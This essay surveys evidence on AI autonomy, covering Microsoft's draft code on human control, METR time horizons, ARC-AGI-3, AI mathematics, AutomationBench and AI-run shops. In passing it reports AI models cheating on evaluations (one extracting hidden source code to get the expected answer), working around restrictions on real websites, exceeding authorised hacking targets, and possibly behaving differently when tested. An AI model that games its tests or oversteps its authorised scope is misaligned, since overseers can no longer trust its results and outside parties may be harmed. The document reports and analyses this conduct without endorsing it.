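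Companies can also restrict a model's autonomy by policy. On September 14, 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Models must also never resist correction or shutdown, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). Microsoft planned to collect public comments for six weeks before using the code in training. Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) reports that the code is meant to guide development from 2027.

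Mustafa Suleyman, who once proposed testing AI by having it run an online business for months, is now in charge of these models. His role doesn't contradict that proposal, because a model that could run the business might still have to ask for permission before signing a lease.

The code would make the removal test harder to apply, though. A bank's rule about signatures ends when the bank cancels it, but a model trained to respect human control might keep stopping after its supervisor had left. The model might still be able to finish the task, so to tell refusal from inability, a tester would have to give it an equally hard task that didn't break any rules.

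Some researchers would restrict AI's autonomy however capable it became. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* that AI that can develop its own objectives must always have responsible human oversight, and they reject lifting this requirement after some period. One of their reasons is that an AI with harmful goals could threaten humanity's existence. A more capable system would make that danger greater, so their demand for oversight can't be a sign that they think AI lacks ability.

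### Abilities that nobody has seen a system use alone

Developers can use the distinction between permission and ability as an excuse. A company could say that its system would work well alone if people let it, and nobody could check this if the system always had a supervisor.

In the worked example, a system that gets 99% of steps right, with a human who catches nine errors in ten, succeeds as often as a system that gets 99.9% right with a human who catches nothing. A record of the corrections would distinguish the two systems, since the first human would make about 90 corrections in 100 tasks and the second would make none.

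Records of corrections can still mislead. If a human fixes an error at step 12, nobody finds out whether the system would have noticed it at step 20. People also step in at the wrong times. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) cites a study in which some users misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent. Many interventions could therefore make a system seem to need more help than it does, while few could mean that its user missed errors or gave it only easy work.

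The obvious solution is to let the system work alone somewhere safe. Flying instructors do this when they let a student fly solo for the first time. They choose a calm day and a short flight, and the student practises handling engine failures in other ways. Feng and colleagues similarly suggest that fully autonomous agents may be justifiable in closed environments where their actions can't affect the outside world.

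Such a trial is much better evidence than supervised success, but it takes many trials to rule out rare failures. A system that fails one task in 100 still has about a 5% chance of completing 300 in a row. The closed environment may also leave out what makes the real job hard, such as customers who change their minds or a supplier who goes bankrupt. And a model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested.

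## How well AI systems solve real problems alone

Most published evidence about AI working alone comes from closed test environments, where failures do little harm. METR runs the best-known tests, which measure how long a task can get before an AI system becomes unlikely to finish it.

### How METR measures time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon. A system with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled human two hours. The horizon measures how difficult a task the system can complete, not how long it can run alone.

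METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR puts together a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task comes with clear instructions, and a program can score the result.
2. Professionals with an average of about five years' experience attempt most of the tasks as quickly as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times.
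3. The AI attempts each task six times, with nobody helping.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the human time, and finds the length at which that chance is 50% or 80%.

METR therefore chooses and specifies the tasks, and software does most of the checking. People still review suspicious runs because models sometimes cheat, so this measure of unsupervised work relies on human supervision afterwards. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored the runs in which it cheated.

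*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a human about a working week. The length of tasks AI can finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months in METR's original data from 2019 to 2025. METR's newest results are in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

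Horizons this long are hard to measure. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its set that were expected to take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. By May it was warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable, which is one reason the November update added longer tasks. The estimates also depend on the analysis. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%.

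The trend in METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if METR's human times were all too high or too low by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

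Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. Raising AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### Work that needs judgment

METR's update also included tasks that no program can score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated the designs from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

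OpenAI reported a similar gap that week, with its models doing worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Naam (2026) compared the companies' internal data with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart and from models' scores on other benchmarks. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. These gaps are too large to ignore, although the ratios compare real data with extrapolations rather than with METR's measurements, and employees may save their hardest problems for AI.

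METR gives a reason to expect some gap. Its tasks contain all the necessary background, so its human completion times are closer to those of a new employee or a freelancer than to those of someone who knows the project well. A bug that takes a newcomer a day to fix might take the program's author twenty minutes. An AI with a time horizon of a working week therefore can't necessarily do an experienced employee's job for a week.

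### Succeeding half the time

A system that succeeds half the time needs someone to check every result, so the 80% horizon is a better guide to unsupervised work than the 50% horizon, and it is usually much shorter. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's figures for that model as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%.

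In September, the Chinese business site Huxiu gave GPT-6 Astra time horizons of 12 hours and 70 minutes in *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), whose title asks why people still won't call such a strong model AGI. These figures aren't conclusive, because METR isn't known to have published them and the 12 hours is less than a third of the working week reported for the same model in November. However, the ratio between the two horizons is almost the same as for Opus 4.5.

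Suppose that a system had the same chance of ruining a task in every hour of human work, however long the task was. Its chance of finishing a task of *t* hours would then be

0.5^(t/12)

if its 50% horizon were 12 hours. Setting this equal to 0.8 gives t = 12 × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 3.9 hours. The reported figure of 70 minutes is less than a third of that. The table compares this constant failure rate with a curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through the two reported figures.

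| Human time for the task | Success with a constant failure rate | Success on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 70 minutes | 93% | 80% |
| 3.9 hours | 80% | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 10% | 33% |

On the fitted curve, the system fails more of the short tasks and completes more of the long ones than it would if its failure rate stayed constant throughout a task. Differences between tasks can explain this. Some short tasks may need a skill the system lacks, while some long ones may consist of work it does easily. A system that notices and repairs its mistakes would also do better on long tasks.

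METR's results for GPT-5 support the first explanation. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With a 50% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would have succeeded on all six attempts at only one task in 64.

In the earlier example of a 100-step task, errors could occur at any step, so someone had to watch the whole time. If a system instead succeeds reliably on some tasks and never on others, a person could leave it alone with the first kind and do the second kind themselves. But they would need to know which tasks were which, and a task's length would be a poor guide.

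The curve is unreliable if extended much further. At 99% success, which an employer might want before leaving a system alone, it would give a horizon of about 19 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

### Games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-3, unlike in METR's tests, the player has to find out what to do. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the four abilities the games test: exploring an unfamiliar environment, working out how it behaves, identifying the goal, and planning how to reach it. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, and nobody tells the player what the guards do or where the exit is.

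ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and people could solve every game. It also counted their moves, since a player who tries everything at random may eventually win without understanding much.

GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead by this measure even after AI could finish the games. Astra's result is good evidence that it can learn something new from very little experience, which is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence.

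The scores depend greatly on the harness. The standard harness is the same for every company's models, and between moves a model keeps only the notes it chose to write. The other also preserves the model's internal reasoning and condenses long histories. Zvi Mowshowitz reported the newer models' results in two November 2026 posts, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

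| Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps its reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning effort | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, best result | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

Fable 5.2 therefore beats both versions of Astra when all three use the standard harness, although headlines about a perfect score might suggest otherwise.

It makes sense to count the second harness as part of the system, because it contains no hints about the games. OpenAI says the settings it changed don't target ARC-AGI-3, and the harness preserves only reasoning that Astra did itself. The people in the comparison also kept their train of thought from one move to the next. A person who had to forget everything except a few written notes after each move would probably do worse too. So 99.9% seems the fairer score for a comparison with humans. It is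 also closer to what customers get, since they normally use a model with its developer's software.

ARC Prize keeps publishing the lower score because it thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, where deciding what to write down is part of the problem. Astra took good notes, using a compact shorthand it invented for objects, rules and plans. But the gap between its two low-effort scores, 17.5% and 98.0%, suggests that it often lost track of games it was able to solve. Huxiu adds that Astra discards its shorthand after use and so can't build on it in later tasks, a weakness that neither harness would fix.

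A third harness, PRO-LONG, let Astra write and run programs. For the maze game, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols. It deserves the credit for these programs, because nobody supplied them. However, the human players had no computer to program, so ARC Prize treats the result as the joint performance of the model and its tools and doesn't compare it with the human baseline.

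ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone but declined to call Astra AGI. It had said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so it didn't change its standard after the result. Its main reason is that the games are small and closed. The same move in the same situation always has the same result, and every game has a fixed goal, whereas a shop's customers may respond differently to the same offer. ARC Prize also defines AGI as the ability to acquire *any* skill a human can, just as efficiently, and success at one kind of game can't show that.

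The benchmark isn't a test of goal initiation either. Astra had to discover goals, but the designers had already chosen them.

### Mathematics from a single prompt

AI's most impressive unsupervised successes have been in mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that had solved or made progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

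People chose and stated the problems, often long before the model existed. The model usually worked without help after the prompt. Checking varied more. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported in November that about 45% of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error the day after releasing them.

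Another AI can do some of the work of checking a result. The AGI Society describes how an internal OpenAI model produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and GPT-6 Astra then put the proof into a form that a computer could verify. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the original problem, because the computer checks only whether the proof establishes the formal statement.

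The model made progress on roughly 9% of the open mathematics problems it received, which is a very good result for such problems. That rate was good enough because failed attempts did no harm, and a reader or a computer can reject a bad proof before anyone relies on it. It would be far too low for most jobs, such as filling prescriptions, even if the successes were the most difficult cases.

### Offices and shops

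OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a similar contrast within one model. Astra solved 97.6% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of problems that would challenge professional mathematicians, but scored 41.4% on AutomationBench.

AutomationBench comes from Zapier, which sells software for connecting office applications, and its tasks resemble the routine work of Zapier's customers. A system might have to read a customer's email, find the right record in a sales database, follow a company's refund policy and update a calendar. It works without help, and some of the records are irrelevant or misleading. Software then checks whether the right information ended up in the right places.

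Most office workers would find these tasks much easier than FrontierMath. But a mathematical problem contains nearly everything needed to solve it, whereas here the system has to work out which of many facts matter, and one wrong entry can spoil the result. The score is rising fast. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, got 18.1%, so 41.4% will probably be surpassed soon.

AI systems can fail at tasks even when software can check the answers, as they do on AutomationBench. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found that Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed the older Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, where automatic checks are also common. Checkable answers make a model easier to train, but some checkable tasks are still harder than others. The low scores on the Remote Labor Index therefore can't be explained only by the fact that people,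 rather than software, judge the work.

Some open-ended projects go well. According to Huxiu, Ethan Mollick, who had early access to Astra, said it could work on a single project for days. One of his examples was a virtual Library of Alexandria that visitors can walk around, with readable scrolls and competing historical accounts of the library's destruction. Mollick chose the project and could judge whether he liked the result. The project took programming, historical research, design and writing, but no other part depended on any one scroll being good.

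In 2025, Anthropic and the AI testing company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month, in an experiment called Project Vend. Claude chose the stock and set the prices, and Andon Labs' staff did the physical work. The shop lost money. Claude turned down $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and told customers to send money to an account it had made up. Newer models did better in a second phase later that year.

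Claude Sonnet 3.7 could have explained why a shop shouldn't sell things below cost, but it failed to apply that knowledge when a customer asked for a discount. The earlier example of an oracle that runs a farm assumed that a system with good judgment would use it whenever a few lines of code prompted it for the next step. Project Vend suggests that real models don't always do this.

A larger experiment reportedly went worse. Huxiu says that an AI-run shop in San Francisco lost $62,000 in its first four months, after the AI fell behind on the rent and carelessly approved employees' requests for leave. The loss alone isn't strong evidence of poor ability, because many new shops lose money at first and nobody gave a human manager the same premises and budget for comparison. The late rent is stronger evidence, because paying on time takes no business talent but does require keeping track of an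 obligation for months without a reminder.

Working alone also involves knowing when to stop and ask a question. Huxiu describes a demonstration in which OpenAI asked two models to build a job-hunting website for someone changing careers. The older model worked for more than 13 minutes without asking anything, while Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person wanted to move into. The older model had to guess the industry, the most important fact about the website, though it would score higher on a crude measure of autonomy such as time worked without help.

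A system can also continue when it should have stopped. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around restrictions, so a system that can act alone may still be unreliable. OpenAI has tested for this by giving models difficult or impossible hacking tasks. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while Astra never did. OpenAI ran the test itself, but the difference suggests that developers can improve this kind of reliability separately from the ability to finish tasks.

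### Proposed tests of general intelligence

In September 2026, the AGI Society compared the public evidence about GPT-6 Astra with a long list of tests that researchers had proposed. For two of them, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the society could cite only results from earlier GPT models. A machine passes the Lovelace Test by creating something that its designers can't explain from its design.

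The Society found that nobody had directly tested Astra on several other proposed dimensions of intelligence. Its list includes the coffee, robot student and employment tests, and an "anytime" test by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe that measures how well a system adapts to a series of automatically generated environments. Because Astra had not been tested on these dimensions, rather than tested and found to fail, the comparison is better evidence that Brockman and Huang spoke too soon than that they were wrong.

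It also includes ten tasks that Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, agreed on for a bet at the end of 2024. Brundage bet that AI would be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. He will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if he loses, and Marcus will pay $2,000 if Brundage wins. The AGI Society notes that both men regarded doing eight of the tasks as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI, and that Marcus cited the tasks in his response to Huang.

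| Task | Must the AI do it with little or no human involvement? | Who could check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film and summarise it without spoilers | Not stated | Anyone who has seen it |
| Answer questions about the characters in a new novel | Not stated | Anyone who has read it |
| Write short biographies without inventing facts | Not stated | A fact-checker |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Not stated | Mostly the game itself |
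| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Not stated | A lawyer |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | No, a non-expert may guide it | Programmers and automatic tests |
| Write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize | Yes | Critics, who may disagree |
| Write screenplays worthy of an Oscar | Yes | Critics, who may disagree |
| Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize | Yes | Other scientists, perhaps years later |
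| Turn written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check | Not stated | A computer, plus someone who checks the statement |

Only seven of the tasks don't explicitly require AI to work almost alone, so to complete eight, it must write a great book or screenplay or make a great discovery with little or no human involvement. Hardly any human could do this, so passing the test can't be a minimum requirement for general intelligence. Passing would still be excellent evidence of it, because the tasks are so varied that training for one would help little with most of the others.

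AI has clearly made progress on some of these tasks. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof is an example of the last one, although that task requires AI to handle arbitrary proofs, not just one. ARC-AGI-3 resembles the video game task, but commercial games are much larger and often depend on quick reactions.

The discovery task could be the hardest to judge. OpenAI's model worked on mathematical problems with almost no help, but people chose the problems. Judges who think choosing the question is part of a great discovery could count this choice as substantial human involvement, while others could say the model made the discovery alone.
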